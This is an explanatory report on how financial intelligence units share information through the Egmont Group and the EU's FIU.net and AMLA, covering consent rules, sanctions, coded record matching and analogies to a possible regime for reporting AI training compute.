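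Foreign information is harder to protect where other agencies search the FIU's database directly, as hundreds do in the United States. If an American analyst filed country B's reply with the SARs, a local sheriff's office could find it. Another rule added in 2025 requires an FIU to store foreign material so that other agencies can access it only to the extent the sender has agreed. A compute unit would need a similar rule from the start, because a foreign reply about a developer's next training run could be very valuable to a competitor or to a ministry that supports one.

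### When a unit may refuse to answer

Country B's FIU can't refuse the request on the grounds that it also involves tax or that bank secrecy laws protect the information, although it may withhold what a lawyer holds under professional privilege. It can't refuse because of an investigation already under way in country B unless answering would impede that investigation. It also can't refuse on the grounds that country A's FIU is a police unit and it is an administrative one. Without this last rule, the differences between FIUs would divide the network, since an office inside a finance ministry might not be willing to deal with a foreign police force.

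An FIU that receives a request may refuse it if the requesting FIU can't keep the information safe, doesn't reciprocate, or has repeatedly cooperated badly, but it must justify the refusal. Egmont's guide with FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC defines reciprocity as both the capacity and the practice of obtaining and sharing similar information. This condition gives members a reason to improve, because other FIUs may stop answering a unit that never answers them. But it could also hurt a new FIU in a poor country, which may be willing to share but have few records to offer.

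### Disclosures that nobody requested

Egmont encourages spontaneous disclosures, such as country A's message to country C about the importer's payment to an account there. The recipient doesn't have to reply, but it should try to report back if the disclosure leads to a successful investigation or prosecution for money laundering or terrorist financing.

The sender often can't tell whether the information will be useful, because it doesn't know what the other unit is working on. If it forwarded every report that mentions a foreign account, the recipient would face the same flood of weak reports that defensive filing produces at home. The guide suggests that FIUs informally discuss beforehand which subjects interest each of them. Country C's FIU might say, for instance, that it wants to hear about hospital contracts but not small transfers between relatives.

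### The Egmont Secure Web

Requests, replies and disclosures travel over the Egmont Secure Web, which the group launched in 1997. FinCEN's *ESW Privacy Impact Assessment* listed the earlier version among FinCEN's own projects. In 2023 the group replaced it with a system that FinCEN helped design and Egmont runs. All the members own the system together, and no single country runs it, which matters because it carries what governments know about suspected criminals. The heads of the FIUs set its strategy and approve its main policies, and a small board drawn from the members helps oversee it. In July 2026 an official of Luxembourg's FIU became the network's representative, and the board had members from Monaco, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

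Members may use other networks that are at least as secure and reliable, such as FIU.net, which links EU FIUs. Staff need individual authorisation for whichever network they use.

Access to a secure channel doesn't give FIUs legal permission to use it. Some countries' laws require a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement between two FIUs, before they exchange anything. Members signed 47 of these at the 2025 annual meeting and 33 at the 2026 one. If every pair of the 186 members needed its own agreement, they would need 17,205 in total. Where national law allows it, the common principles replace most of these agreements, which may be Egmont's most useful contribution.

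The Egmont Group is also developing a matching system for the Secure Web, which it expects to speed up exchanges by automating part of the work. Such systems usually compare lists of names from two or more offices, often in coded form, and show which names appear on more than one list. This would help analysts find out which countries to ask, which the request procedure handles badly. The payment showed the analyst that she should write to country B. If the importer's director also had an account in country D, nothing in her file would indicate it, and the rules prevent her from asking everyone. A match could point her to country D, but country D would also learn that country A has the director in its files, so a matching system needs its own rules about who learns what.

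A guide by Egmont and its partners mentions, among other techniques, secure multi-party computation, which lets several offices calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Matching records between countries might be more important for compute than for money. A developer that split a training run between providers in three countries could stay below the reporting threshold in each, and no national compute unit would have a reason to ask the others about it.

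### A raid near Manila

The Philippine FIU won Egmont's award for the best case of 2024 with an investigation that began when police raided a compound near Manila on 13 March that year. Investigators found that a licensed offshore gaming company there was running romance and cryptocurrency scams, in which workers posed as possible partners online, then persuaded people to invest in schemes that never paid out. The police freed 630 people, many of them foreigners whom traffickers had forced to do the work. Suspicion soon fell on the town's mayor, who owned half of the company that owned the compound.

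The FIU went through the accounts of the mayor, her family and her businesses. The reports it held recorded 17.1 million pesos in cash in 2018 and 219.8 million in 2019, after the gaming business arrived. The FIU could do this part alone, but three of her four partners in the company were foreigners and it had little information on them. It therefore asked several foreign FIUs over the Secure Web about the partners' transactions, travel and property.

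The replies showed that two people under investigation were among a group convicted abroad in 2023 in a large money-laundering case, and that another was wanted in his home country over illegal gambling. A European FIU reported that one of them had bought assets worth about €2.6 million in its country. The Philippine FIU could not have these seized based on a message between FIUs. It had to request mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence or enforcement from another. That procedure is slower, and much of the reason FIUs exchange information directly is to avoid it early in a case.

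In July 2024 a court froze the group's assets in the Philippines, and the state hopes to confiscate property worth about 5 billion pesos ($86.9 million). In January 2025 prosecutors approved 62 counts of money laundering against the mayor and 31 others. The trials were still going on when the Egmont Group described the case in its annual report.

This case began with a police raid rather than an exchange of information between FIUs, and most of the money was in the Philippines. Foreign FIUs provided information on the background of the mayor's partners and on the European property. At the time of the report, the Philippine FIU was still waiting for replies from some foreign authorities. Awards go to cases that went well, so this case does not show how often requests produce nothing useful.

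### The figures for 2024

The Egmont Group collects totals from its members every year. The last column of this table compares each figure with the number of SARs, a category that includes the "unusual transaction reports" some countries use.

| Members' totals for 2024 | Number | Per 1,000 SARs |
|---|---|---|
| SARs received | 22,601,956 | 1,000 |
| Requests from one member to another | 22,625 | 1.0 |
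| Spontaneous disclosures to foreign FIUs and other foreign authorities | 106,736 | 4.7 |
| Cash transaction reports | 305,117,753 | about 13,500 |
| Other threshold reports | 852,208,870 | about 37,700 |

Members sent each other about one request for every thousand SARs they received. Requests are therefore selective, and almost no bank reports lead to one. There are few enough requests for people to handle each one individually. If the totals come from the same 139 units that answered Egmont's 2025 survey, each unit sent about 163 requests on average, or roughly three a week.

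The ratio is a poor measure of whether FIUs cooperate enough. A request may concern one person or more than fifty, and one SAR can lead to requests to four countries. Most SARs probably have no foreign side. A US bank's report about forged cheques in Ohio, for example, gives no reason to contact a foreign FIU. FinCEN alone receives nearly five million SARs a year, equal to about a fifth of the world total used here. If the US changed its rules and halved that number, the ratio would rise noticeably even if FIUs sent no more requests. Egmont warns that totals change with national laws, technology and the number of units that submit figures.

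The figures also don't show how many requests got a useful answer, or how many cross-border cases went unnoticed because nobody thought to ask. To estimate how many went unnoticed, someone would have to sample SARs with a foreign connection and check what the other country's FIU held on the same people.

Spontaneous disclosures appear to outnumber requests by almost five to one, but the disclosure count includes those sent directly to foreign police and other authorities, while the request count includes only those between Egmont members. The disclosure total may also come largely from a few very active FIUs.

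### What evaluators found in 23 jurisdictions

FATF and its regional bodies send teams to assess how well each country's anti-money-laundering system works. The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) contains the full comparison of these assessments mentioned earlier. It covers the 23 members of Egmont's Europe II region, which includes Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the UK and several very small jurisdictions such as Monaco. The FIUs of Azerbaijan and Gibraltar led the work. They took the key findings and recommendations from evaluation reports dated between 2015 and 2024, sorted them into themes, and counted how many jurisdictions each theme applied to.

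Of the eleven outcomes evaluators rate, the two most relevant here are how well a country cooperates with other countries and how well its authorities use financial intelligence.

| Evaluators' rating | International cooperation | Use of financial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 |
| Substantial | 14 | 5 |
| Moderate | 8 | 15 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The cooperation rating covers a country's police, prosecutors and courts as well as its FIU, so it only partly measures exchange through Egmont. Still, evaluators consistently complained that many FIUs were slow to reply. Even in some jurisdictions with a substantial rating, a reply could take several months. Often the FIU was waiting for a bank or another agency in its own country to supply the information, or had no system for deciding which requests to handle first. A faster network would do little to shorten these delays. If national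 compute units exchanged reports in the same way, the answer to an urgent question would take as long as the cloud company in the other country took to find it.

Evaluators also found that FIUs tended to wait for requests before sharing information. Spontaneous disclosures were few both in jurisdictions rated moderate and in those rated substantial. This is a little surprising given the worldwide total of more than 100,000, and suggests that a few units account for much of that total. San Marino, the only jurisdiction rated high for cooperation, answered urgent requests within days and often sent information unprompted. Even there, waiting for a foreign FIU's consent delayed investigations, which is hard to reconcile with the analysis's description elsewhere of San Marino's cooperation as free of legal and practical impediments.

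The main difficulty in the use of financial intelligence was with the police. Evaluators criticised how investigators used the FIU's work in 12 of the 15 jurisdictions rated moderate in this area, and in none rated substantial or high. The analysis therefore treats police use as decisive. This is plausible, but the test is partly circular because the rating measures how well the authorities use financial intelligence, so a country whose police ignore it is unlikely to score well. Evaluators also criticised the quality of SARs in 8 of the same 15 jurisdictions.

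Comparing the ratings for each jurisdiction avoids some of that problem. Of the 15 jurisdictions rated substantial or high for cooperation, only three (Andorra, Israel and San Marino) reached that level for using intelligence. Of the eight rated moderate for cooperation, three did (Albania, Switzerland and Ukraine). Gibraltar and the Isle of Man cooperated well with other countries but received the lowest rating for using intelligence at home. This comparison can't establish much, because it covers only 23 jurisdictions and the evaluations are up to nine years apart. But it gives no sign that an FIU's good relations abroad lead its own police to use what it sends them. All of the reports also predate the 2025 changes to the Principles.

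## Who may join the Egmont Group, and how members are disciplined

Under Egmont's rules, members should answer requests promptly and keep foreign information safe, yet evaluators found many European FIUs slow to reply. Egmont can choose which units to admit and can suspend or expel those that break its rules, but it can't give orders to the governments that fund the units and write their laws.

### How a unit joins

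The Egmont Group's Charter, which the members last revised in November 2025, sets three conditions for joining. A candidate must meet the definition of an FIU that Egmont shares with FATF. It must be fully operational, which presumably excludes an office that exists only on paper. It must also be willing and legally able to exchange information with all the other members, so a unit can't join and then deal only with its government's allies.

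Whether a unit can join depends partly on its country. Egmont expects the country to have criminalized money laundering and terrorist financing, and to require banks to report suspicions. It also accepts only one FIU per jurisdiction, so that foreign analysts know which unit to contact.

Existing members sponsor candidates and help them prepare. In 2024–25 seven African units, including those of Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, sponsored applicants. A working group of officials from member FIUs then checks the candidate's laws and operations. According to the Egmont Group's annual report, the working group considered five applications that year and sent two forward for approval.

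The heads of all member FIUs make the final decision by consensus, which the Charter defines as general agreement after they have duly considered any formal and substantiated objection. The Egmont Group's chair decides whether an objection is substantiated, and can stop a single member from blocking a decision if she thinks the others have dealt with its objection.

Suppose country A's FIU objects to a candidate from country D because D has no law protecting foreign information. If D passes such a law, the chair can treat the objection as settled even if country A still objects. If D does nothing, the objection stands. The heads of the member FIUs can hear appeals against the chair's decisions, but they too decide by consensus, so in practice the chair probably has a good deal of discretion.

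The Egmont Group grew from 13 founding units to 151 members in about twenty years, and to 182 by its July 2025 meeting. EAG (2025), FATF's regional counterpart for Eurasia, counted 181 at that meeting because it left out Nauru. Four more African units brought the total to 186 in July 2026. Much of the recent growth has come from regions where Egmont had few members. These regions supplied 45% of members in 2025, up from 40% in 2022, when the current strategic plan began.

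The total counts units, not states. Jersey, Guernsey and the Cayman Islands each have an FIU in the group, as do Kosovo, Palestine and Taiwan, whose statehood many governments dispute. Under Egmont's rules, membership neither requires nor implies international recognition.

### Who runs the group and who pays

The heads of the FIUs meet at least once a year and approve the budget, the strategy and any sanctions. Between meetings, a committee of about twenty officials advises them. A secretariat runs the Secure Web from day to day, organises meetings and collects information about members' compliance. Members lend it staff at their own expense. According to the annual report, nine units lent it twelve officials, including one whom Taiwan has provided since 2015.

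Every member pays an annual contribution, which consists of a base amount and an additional amount that rises progressively with the country's means. The formula weights gross domestic product (GDP) at 75% and GDP per person at 25%. If two countries have equal GDP, the one with fewer people therefore pays more, unless a minimum or maximum applies. The Charter does not set the sums. The heads review the contributions each year to allow for inflation, the number of members and the cost of the Secure Web.

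Members and other bodies can also make voluntary contributions, which the secretariat and the committee check for links to crime and conflicts of interest. Much of this money pays for training. Donors in 2024–25 included the US State Department, Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Taiwan.

### Eighteen tests of independence

A minister who controls an FIU can use it against rivals, and a foreign unit that shares information with that FIU may be helping the minister do so. In July 2025 the heads of the member FIUs approved 18 requirements for an independent FIU, and in November they added these to the Charter. EAG notes that the principles had previously appeared only in internal guidance. A few repeat existing FATF requirements, but most go further.

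Three of them show how much detail the new rules contain:

- **Freedom to carry out its functions.** The unit must set its own priorities and choose which data to use, how to analyse them and when to close a case. It must decide who receives its intelligence, in what form, and which requests to answer. It also needs to be able to obtain information without relying on a third party.
- **Separation from a host organisation.** A unit inside a larger body must keep its functions and resources apart. It needs its own computer servers, its own document system and premises that only its staff can enter. The host can't reassign staff without the explicit approval of the FIU's head, and the unit should have a say in the host's management and strategy.
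- **Appointment of the head.** The process must be apolitical, timely, transparent and based on merit, with safeguards so that the head does not feel beholden to whoever made the appointment. It should leave no gap between one head and the next.

The rule on hosts could be expensive for the many units that share buildings and computer systems with a police force or ministry. Reviewers must also check how independent a unit is in practice, since a government can follow the law as written and still phone the unit's head about a case.

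Egmont does not treat all 18 as equally serious. *Support and Compliance Process*, which the Egmont Group (2026) updated in June, assigns a level of risk to a breach of each of its 68 membership requirements. About 40 of them are high risk. These are the levels for some of the independence rules:

| Requirement | Risk if a unit fails to meet it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to receive, analyse and disseminate information | High |
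| Apolitical appointment of the head, on merit | High |
| Legal protection for staff who act in good faith | High |
| Separation from the host organisation | Medium |
| Dismissal of the head only for documented failings | Medium |
| Integrity of staff and management | Low |
| Authority to decide on official travel | Low |

Some of these risk levels are hard to defend. A minister who can dismiss the head of an FIU at will has about as much influence as one who chose the head, yet Egmont rates the first problem medium risk and the second high. The low rating for staff integrity is also surprising after the insider leak behind the FinCEN Files, although the separate rules on protecting information are mostly rated high risk.

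Until 30 November 2028, Egmont won't review or sanction existing members over the revised provisions as long as they can show that they are working to implement them. A unit can ask for more time if it can substantiate difficulties, including constraints in its country's legal system.

### From a complaint to a suspension

Four events can start the Support and Compliance Process. One member may formally complain about another, or a unit may report a significant change in its own powers or structure. FATF or one of its regional bodies may publish a poor evaluation of a unit's country. A unit may also fail to meet a basic duty of membership, such as paying its contribution.

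Suppose country A's FIU learns that country B's FIU gave country A's file on the furniture importer to the tax office without asking. Country A must first try to settle the matter directly, perhaps with a regional representative as mediator. If that fails, it sends Egmont's executive secretary a letter naming the rules it believes country B's FIU broke, with supporting documents.

The regional representatives then look up the risk level. For a low-risk breach, they would refer country B's unit for training or advice and close the case. Using foreign information without consent is high risk, so the case goes to the same working group that reviews new members. An expert from a member FIU investigates, and country B's unit can present its side. If the working group confirms the breach and country B's unit is willing to correct it, the unit must draw up an action plan with specific deadlines.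 The working group approves the plan and monitors it.

A medium-risk breach leads to an action plan only if the unit's own remedies and Egmont's support don't solve the problem. That support depends on the staff and money available.

If the unit refuses to act, can't commit to a plan or doesn't complete it in time, the committee can recommend sanctions to the heads. Only the heads can impose them. The process lists seven measures, and the heads may use others:

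1. a warning;
2. a warning of suspension, which gives the unit one year to take concrete measures;
3. a ban from Egmont meetings;
4. a ban from training;
5. loss of access to the Secure Web;
6. suspension;
7. removal from the group.

The heads normally remove a unit only in extreme cases, when it shows no ability or will to improve. The one-year warning can be extended if the unit has made substantial progress, but a new promise alone isn't enough to lift it.

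A suspended unit loses access to the Secure Web and may not take part in any Egmont activity, but it must still pay its contribution. The process doesn't forbid other FIUs from corresponding with it, but its analysts would have to find another secure channel and persuade each foreign unit that their office could still protect what it received. In a case like the importer's, the money could leave the account in country C before they did so.

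Egmont can act much faster when a unit threatens its security. If there is substantiated evidence of such a threat, the chair can cut off the unit's access to the Secure Web after consulting the committee. She must report this to the heads immediately so that they can confirm the decision.

If a unit does not pay its contribution, the secretariat sends reminders 30 and 60 days after the due date. After 90 days it adds a 25% surcharge, and 30 days later the committee can recommend sanctions. If the debt is still unpaid after 15 months, the heads may consider removing the unit. The process sets no comparable deadline for a unit that gives poor answers to the letters it receives.

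Poor performance in a FATF evaluation rarely leads to sanctions. If evaluators find a gap in the law, the case may end in an action plan, but if the law is adequate and the FIU uses it poorly, Egmont offers support and closes the case. Of the 23 European jurisdictions compared in the previous section, 20 had a moderate or low rating for international cooperation, for the use of financial intelligence, or for both. Those ratings don't always reflect the FIU's own work, but a rule that punished every weak result would put much of the membership at risk of sanctions. A unit that replies late year after year will usually face an action plan only if another member complains.

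Members seldom complain. In 2024–25 the working group reviewed two formal complaints under the earlier version of the process and found both units non-compliant with some requirements. The annual report doesn't name the units. The heads decide whether to make a sanction public, so a unit may have been suspended without outsiders knowing.

### Nigeria, suspended and restored

Nigeria's suspension is the best-known case. In 2017 its FIU was part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), the country's main anti-corruption police. That July, the heads of Egmont's member FIUs suspended the unit after it repeatedly failed to address their concerns. They doubted that it could protect confidential information, including details from suspicious activity reports and from foreign FIUs, and it was unclear to them whether the unit was legally independent of the EFCC.

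The unit could not fix this itself, because its position was set by legislation. In 2018 Nigeria passed a law that separated it from the EFCC and housed it within the central bank as its own body. Egmont lifted the suspension that September, about fourteen months after imposing it.

Nigeria's unit has since become one of the more active members. By 2025 one of its officials was a vice-chair of Egmont, and the unit had lent the secretariat an officer and sponsored candidates for membership.

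Nigeria's case suggests that a suspension can push a government to change its law. But Nigeria wanted its financial intelligence unit back in the network, and the new law strengthened an office that already existed. A government that had deliberately put its unit under political control might have reacted differently.

### Russia after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when both countries' FIUs belonged to Egmont, raised a problem that the Support and Compliance Process does not cover. FATF suspended Russia's membership a year later, but the Egmont Group's 2024–25 annual report still lists Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring, among the 182 members.

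The same report describes a completed project on how Egmont can withstand "geopolitical situations". After studying recent events, which the description does not name, the project recommended that Egmont add no new rules, rely on its existing documents and emergency powers, keep to its technical mission and remain apolitical. The Egmont Group's statement after its July 2026 meeting announces no measure against Russia's unit.

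The published documents indicate that Russia's unit, Rosfinmonitoring, was still a member in 2025 and that Egmont chose not to create a special procedure for cases like this one. They don't establish whether Rosfinmonitoring has full access to the Secure Web, because a suspended unit remains a member and Egmont can restrict access without announcing it.

The choice is consistent with how the group works, because all four triggers concern the FIU or the rules that govern it, and invading a neighbour breaches none of Egmont's requirements for an FIU. The chair could use her emergency power if Russia's unit threatened the network's security, but she would need evidence about the unit itself. Other members can still refuse the unit's requests in individual cases.

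### Why China is absent

The 2024–25 list includes the FIUs of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan but not that of mainland China. The four units that joined in 2026 were all African, so mainland China's had still not joined. China has belonged to FATF since 2007, and under FATF's standard an FIU should apply to join Egmont.

Taiwan's membership is the usual explanation for China's absence from the group. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and objects when international bodies treat it as a separate country. If China joined, the Charter would require its unit to be willing to exchange information with Taiwan's, as with any other member's. Taiwan's unit is also prominent in the group. It was one of the legal reviewers of membership applications in 2024–25, and it won the award for the best case in 2026.

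Taiwan's membership is probably not the only reason China has stayed out of Egmont. Both belong to the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, FATF's regional body, where Taiwan uses the name "Chinese Taipei", whereas Egmont lists it as "Taiwan". China may object to the name as much as to the membership, or it may have other reasons to prefer dealing with foreign units one at a time.

China's unit, which is part of the central bank, exchanges information under bilateral memoranda of understanding with individual FIUs, so it can choose its partners and negotiate terms with each. But a foreign unit without an agreement may have no established way to request information, and China's analysts don't have access to the Secure Web. If rival AI powers used the same arrangement, the most important exchange of compute reports could depend on a single bilateral agreement.

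### What Egmont can compel

The Charter binds FIUs, but they can't meet many of its requirements on their own. A unit can't pass a law against terrorist financing, set its own budget or decide how ministers appoint its head. Egmont seems to recognise this, as it allows for legal constraints in the grace period and acknowledges in its process that some problems are beyond a unit's direct control. Even so, a unit that can't commit to an action plan because of such a problem may face sanctions over something only its parliament can change.

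The head of an FIU can use the threat of losing access to the Egmont Secure Web as an argument at home. A unit under review may show Egmont's findings to its national authorities, and the threat may persuade a finance minister more than a general appeal for independence. It is weak where the government receives little foreign information or values it less than control of the unit.

FATF has more influence than Egmont because it evaluates countries and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses, which can make foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. Its evaluators can also consider how well an FIU cooperates abroad, so losing access to Egmont could damage a country's next rating. Egmont can't fine a government, order it to answer a particular request or make it keep a useful FIU open.

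## The European Union's FIU.net and its new authority

Unlike the Egmont Group, the EU can pass laws that bind its member states, and the European Commission can take a state that breaks them to court. The EU also has a new agency, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which coordinates the national FIUs. EU law already obliges an FIU to pass on a report that concerns another member state, and AMLA is drafting the rules for deciding when a report concerns another state.

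The units exchange information over FIU.net, a secure network that several of them started in 2002. According to IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live*, all 27 national FIUs now use it, along with Norway's FIU and Europol, the EU's police agency. Sayari, a compliance software company, reports that Iceland and Liechtenstein will join, which would bring the number of FIUs to 30. As in the Egmont Group, each FIU keeps its own files. But FIU.net has had a matching tool called ma3tch for more than a decade, while Egmont is still developing one.

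### Finding a match without showing the files

The analyst in country A had no way to discover whether the importer's director had an account in country D. Ma3tch addresses this problem because it can show that both countries' FIUs have a record on the same person before either opens its files to the other.

FCInet, a network of tax and financial-crime investigators, uses the same tool. According to FCInet, an office chooses some of its records, and the software turns them into a "filter" made of codes. The office also chooses who receives the filter, and the receiving office compares it with its own data on its own computers.

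A common way to make such codes is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a small change gives a completely different one, and reversing the calculation is impractical. Hashing hides who somebody is but still shows whether two records refer to the same person (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024, *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*).

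Suppose the importer's director is called Marta Kovač. Country A's FIU has three people in its filter, and country D's FIU has two in its records. Both write names in lower case without accents, followed by the date of birth. The codes here are invented.

| FIU | Record in standard form | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | kovac marta 19790314 | 7f2c |
| Country A | berg jon 19851102 | a91e |
| Country A | duarte lena 19900727 | 03d8 |
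| Country D | kovac marta 19790314 | 7f2c |
| Country D | nowak piotr 19680119 | c644 |

Country A sends only its three codes. Country D's computer finds 7f2c among its own codes and looks up whom it belongs to. Country D's FIU now has good reason to think that country A has a file on Kovač, but it learns very little from the two codes that don't match. An analyst can then send an ordinary request, with names and reasons.

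The match doesn't show why either office has her on file. She could be a suspect in country A and the victim of a stolen identity in country D.

### Misspelt names and false matches

If a clerk in country D typed "Kovacs" or swapped the day and month in a date of birth, the codes would have nothing in common and the match would fail. *Private and Secure Fuzzy Name Matching* proposes a way to compare encrypted names between institutions, because different data sets often record the same account holder's name differently.

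Software can tolerate some spelling differences. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, developed a matching method for EU police forces that compares coded data and still finds similar spellings, such as Thomas and Tomas. Names from other scripts are harder to match, since an Arabic name may reach one bank as Mohamed and another as Muhammad. OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, a guide to software that checks names against sanctions lists, warns of higher error rates when comparing names across writing systems. It also mentions company names with a misspelt legal form, such as "Lymited".

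A more tolerant system produces more false matches, in which the codes agree but the people differ. Two people may share a name and a birthday, or two different names may happen to produce the same code. The second risk depends on the length of the code. A code of four characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has 16<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 possible values. If one FIU sends 1,000 such codes and the other compares them with 10,000 records, the number of accidental matches to expect is

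1,000 × 10,000 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 153

With eight characters there are about 4.3 billion possible values, and the expected number falls to 0.002. Longer codes therefore save analysts a lot of wasted work but protect the people on the list less.

### Turning the codes back into names

Although a hash function can't be reversed, anyone who knows which one the offices use can apply it to every name they have. Suppose an official in country D has a register of 50 million residents and hashes every name to look for matches with country A's list. With eight-character codes, a resident who matches is almost certainly the person on the list. With four-character codes, about 760 residents match each entry, and the official can't tell which of them is the person listed.

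A short code gives people some protection because it is ambiguous, but it also produces many false matches. The offices can also mix a secret key into the calculation. This protects the list from outsiders who intercept it, but not from the members, who all have the key. Li and colleagues say that hashing alone may not be enough in riskier settings.

EU data-protection law applies to pseudonymous data, which somebody could link back to a person with extra information, but not to anonymous data. *Privacy by design and anonymisation techniques in action* (Balboni and Macenaite, 2013) uses ma3tch as a case study of anonymisation, whereas FCInet says that the tool pseudonymises data. FCInet's description seems safer, at least for codes long enough to single somebody out.

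Li and colleagues describe a stronger method, called private set intersection. Let country A's list contain the numbers 3 and 7, which stand for two people. Country A writes a formula that equals zero only for those numbers:

f(x) = (x − 3)(x − 7) = x² − 10x + 21

Country A encrypts the coefficients of f(x) = x² − 10x + 21 so that others can calculate with them but not read them, and sends them to country D. Country D's records contain 7 and 9. For each record d, country D picks a random number r and calculates r × f(d) + d, and the result stays encrypted. For 7, f(d) is zero, so the result is 7 whatever r is. For 9, f(d) is 12, so if r is 5 the result is 5 × 12 + 9 = 69. Country A decrypts 7 and 69 and recognises 7, but it can't get from 69 back to 9 because it doesn't know r. Country D learns nothing about who is on country A's list. Real systems use far larger numbers.

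The method assumes that both offices follow the steps honestly. It also doesn't stop an office from searching the other's data without a specific suspicion. Li and colleagues note that an office can recover the other's entire data set by repeating the comparison with enough different lists. One proposed remedy adds random noise to the results, which makes them less accurate. Among FIUs, having an outsider inspect a log of who searched for what may help as much.

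Coded names would protect compute reports much less than they protect SARs. Perhaps a few hundred companies in the world could pay for a training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, whereas a country has millions of residents. Anyone holding a foreign office's list could code all the companies' names on a laptop in under a second and match them to the list.

### From Europol to the Commission

Europol ran the technical side of FIU.net for some years, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, objected. Europol's founding law limits whose data it may process, mainly to suspects, convicted offenders and other people connected with a crime, such as victims and witnesses. A SAR may name a customer outside these categories whose bank merely found a payment odd. Although Europol only administered the system, it was still processing personal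 data, because EU law counts storing or transmitting such data as processing.

By July 2020 the Commission was looking for another arrangement for FIU.net, and the EDPS (2020) welcomed this in an opinion on the EU's anti-money-laundering plans. The Commission has hosted the network since 2021 and launched a rebuilt version on 3 February 2025. Europol is still connected as a user.

The dispute was about who may hold the data, so better encryption or matching would not have settled it. An international hub that only carried messages between national compute units could face the same objection if its host had no legal right to handle those messages. The Egmont Group avoids part of this problem because its members own the Secure Web together.

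### The authority in Frankfurt

AMLA was legally established in June 2024 and began work in Frankfurt in July 2025. It plans to employ more than 400 people. Many of them will supervise banks, because AMLA will directly oversee 40 selected firms from 2028, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Will you be directly supervised by AMLA*. AMLA's other main task is to support the FIUs, and the law that created it also requires it to take over running FIU.net from the Commission.

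AMLA can organise a joint analysis, in which several FIUs work on one case. In the importer's case, officers from countries A, B and C would pool their information on the hospital contract, the importer and the account in country C, and write up the result together. AMLA doesn't receive SARs from banks or replace any national unit.

An FIU that sees a need for a joint analysis notifies AMLA, which invites the other units concerned. A unit may decline, but it has to give its reasons in writing. AMLA's own staff may see the case data only if the participating units explicitly agree. So AMLA can make refusing embarrassing but can't order a unit to take part, and in this respect it isn't much stronger than Egmont.

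### When a report must cross a border

AMLA can also draft binding rules, which become law only if the Commission adopts them. One draft, in AMLA's *Final Report Draft Implementing Technical Standards* (2026), sets the format of every exchange between EU FIUs. It distinguishes two ways of passing on a report before the FIU that received it has analysed it.

A *cross-border report* is a SAR that one FIU forwards in full to another. For example, a payment company with its head office in country A may sell accounts over the internet to people in country D. It files its SARs with country A's FIU, even when the customer and the money are in country D. If the head office is the only link to country A, that FIU must promptly forward the full report. Country D's FIU may then use it like one of its own, subject to its national law, without asking for consent.

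A *cross-border dissemination* contains only key data from the report. It suits a case with links to both countries, such as the importer's, if countries A, B and C are all in the EU. Country A's FIU would keep the bank's report and send countries B and C the main facts in fixed data fields. The fields may cover only the report's primary subjects and any other people for whom the system has found a "full positive hit". The sender expects no reply. If country B's FIU wants to know more, it sends a request.

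AMLA has drafted a separate set of criteria for deciding which reports go where. AMLA (2026) published them for consultation on 6 July, explaining that FIUs' current practices developed over time and differ between countries. The criteria rely on structured data so that FIU.net can apply them automatically, and AMLA expects this to reduce both over-sharing and under-sharing. For example, a simple criterion could select every report whose main subject lives in another member state, but it would work only if banks put the address in the right field. According to *AMLA Public Consultation*, a notice by Malta's FIU (the FIAU), reports now differ between member states, and AMLA is preparing a common format for them too.

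The consultation ran until 6 October 2026, according to International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges*. *Annex XI Planning on RTS/ITS/GL (2026)* schedules the final draft for the last quarter of the year, so the criteria may still change. AMLA's format rules cite the future criteria as a 2027 regulation.

The format rules are further along, as AMLA has finished its draft. Most of the rules will apply 20 days after the EU publishes the adopted version. FIUs now often attach documents in their own formats to their messages, with varying levels of detail. From 10 July 2028, they will have to enter the required information in FIU.net's fields. One respondent wanted to postpone all the rules until that date, but AMLA refused because it wanted common wording on consent sooner.

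That wording changes the prior-consent rule considerably. The draft templates select general consent by default, which lets the receiving FIU pass the information to any competent authority in its country. A unit that wants the information to stay within the receiving FIU has to select that option and, where possible, say why. Under Egmont's rules, silence counts as consent only for the authorities the requesting unit has named.

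AMLA also considered the opposite default, under which the receiving FIU could not pass information on unless the sender allowed it. AMLA conceded that this would be more secure but rejected it, partly because EU law requires units to give consent promptly and as widely as possible, so most senders would have to change the default every time. The reasoning is sensible, but AMLA had no figures on how many consent requests cause delays or how long the delays last.

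### Sharing by rule and sharing on request

Egmont requests are few, and each comes with a reason, but they miss anything that no analyst noticed. Under an automatic rule, country C's FIU would learn of the importer's payment even if country A's analyst took no action.

The drawback of cross-border dissemination is the volume of reports. If each of the 27 EU units forwarded 1,000 reports a year to each of the others, FIU.net would carry 27 × 26 × 1,000 = 702,000 reports, and every unit would receive 26,000. A badly chosen criterion could produce far more, as the Dutch indicator for high-risk countries did within the Netherlands. Sending only key data makes each report quicker to sort but doesn't reduce the number of reports. The sender expects no answer, so it may never learn that the data were useless unless it asks for feedback.

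Automatic sharing also spreads suspicions that no analyst has checked. If the bank in country A was wrong about a customer, FIUs in two or three countries may hold the mistaken report, and the customer is even less likely to find out. One contribution to AMLA's consultation on the format asked for safeguards on data protection and proportionality. The limit on whose data a dissemination may contain helps with these concerns, but it doesn't help the person whom the bank wrongly reported.

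EU governments can accept these risks more easily than Egmont's members could, because the 27 states apply the same data-protection law and are subject to the same court. AMLA describes the principles of bodies such as the Egmont Group as non-binding. Egmont can suspend a member that breaks its principles, but no court will enforce them. All 186 members are unlikely to agree to send their reports automatically to the unit of any country involved in a payment, with permission to pass them on given in advance.

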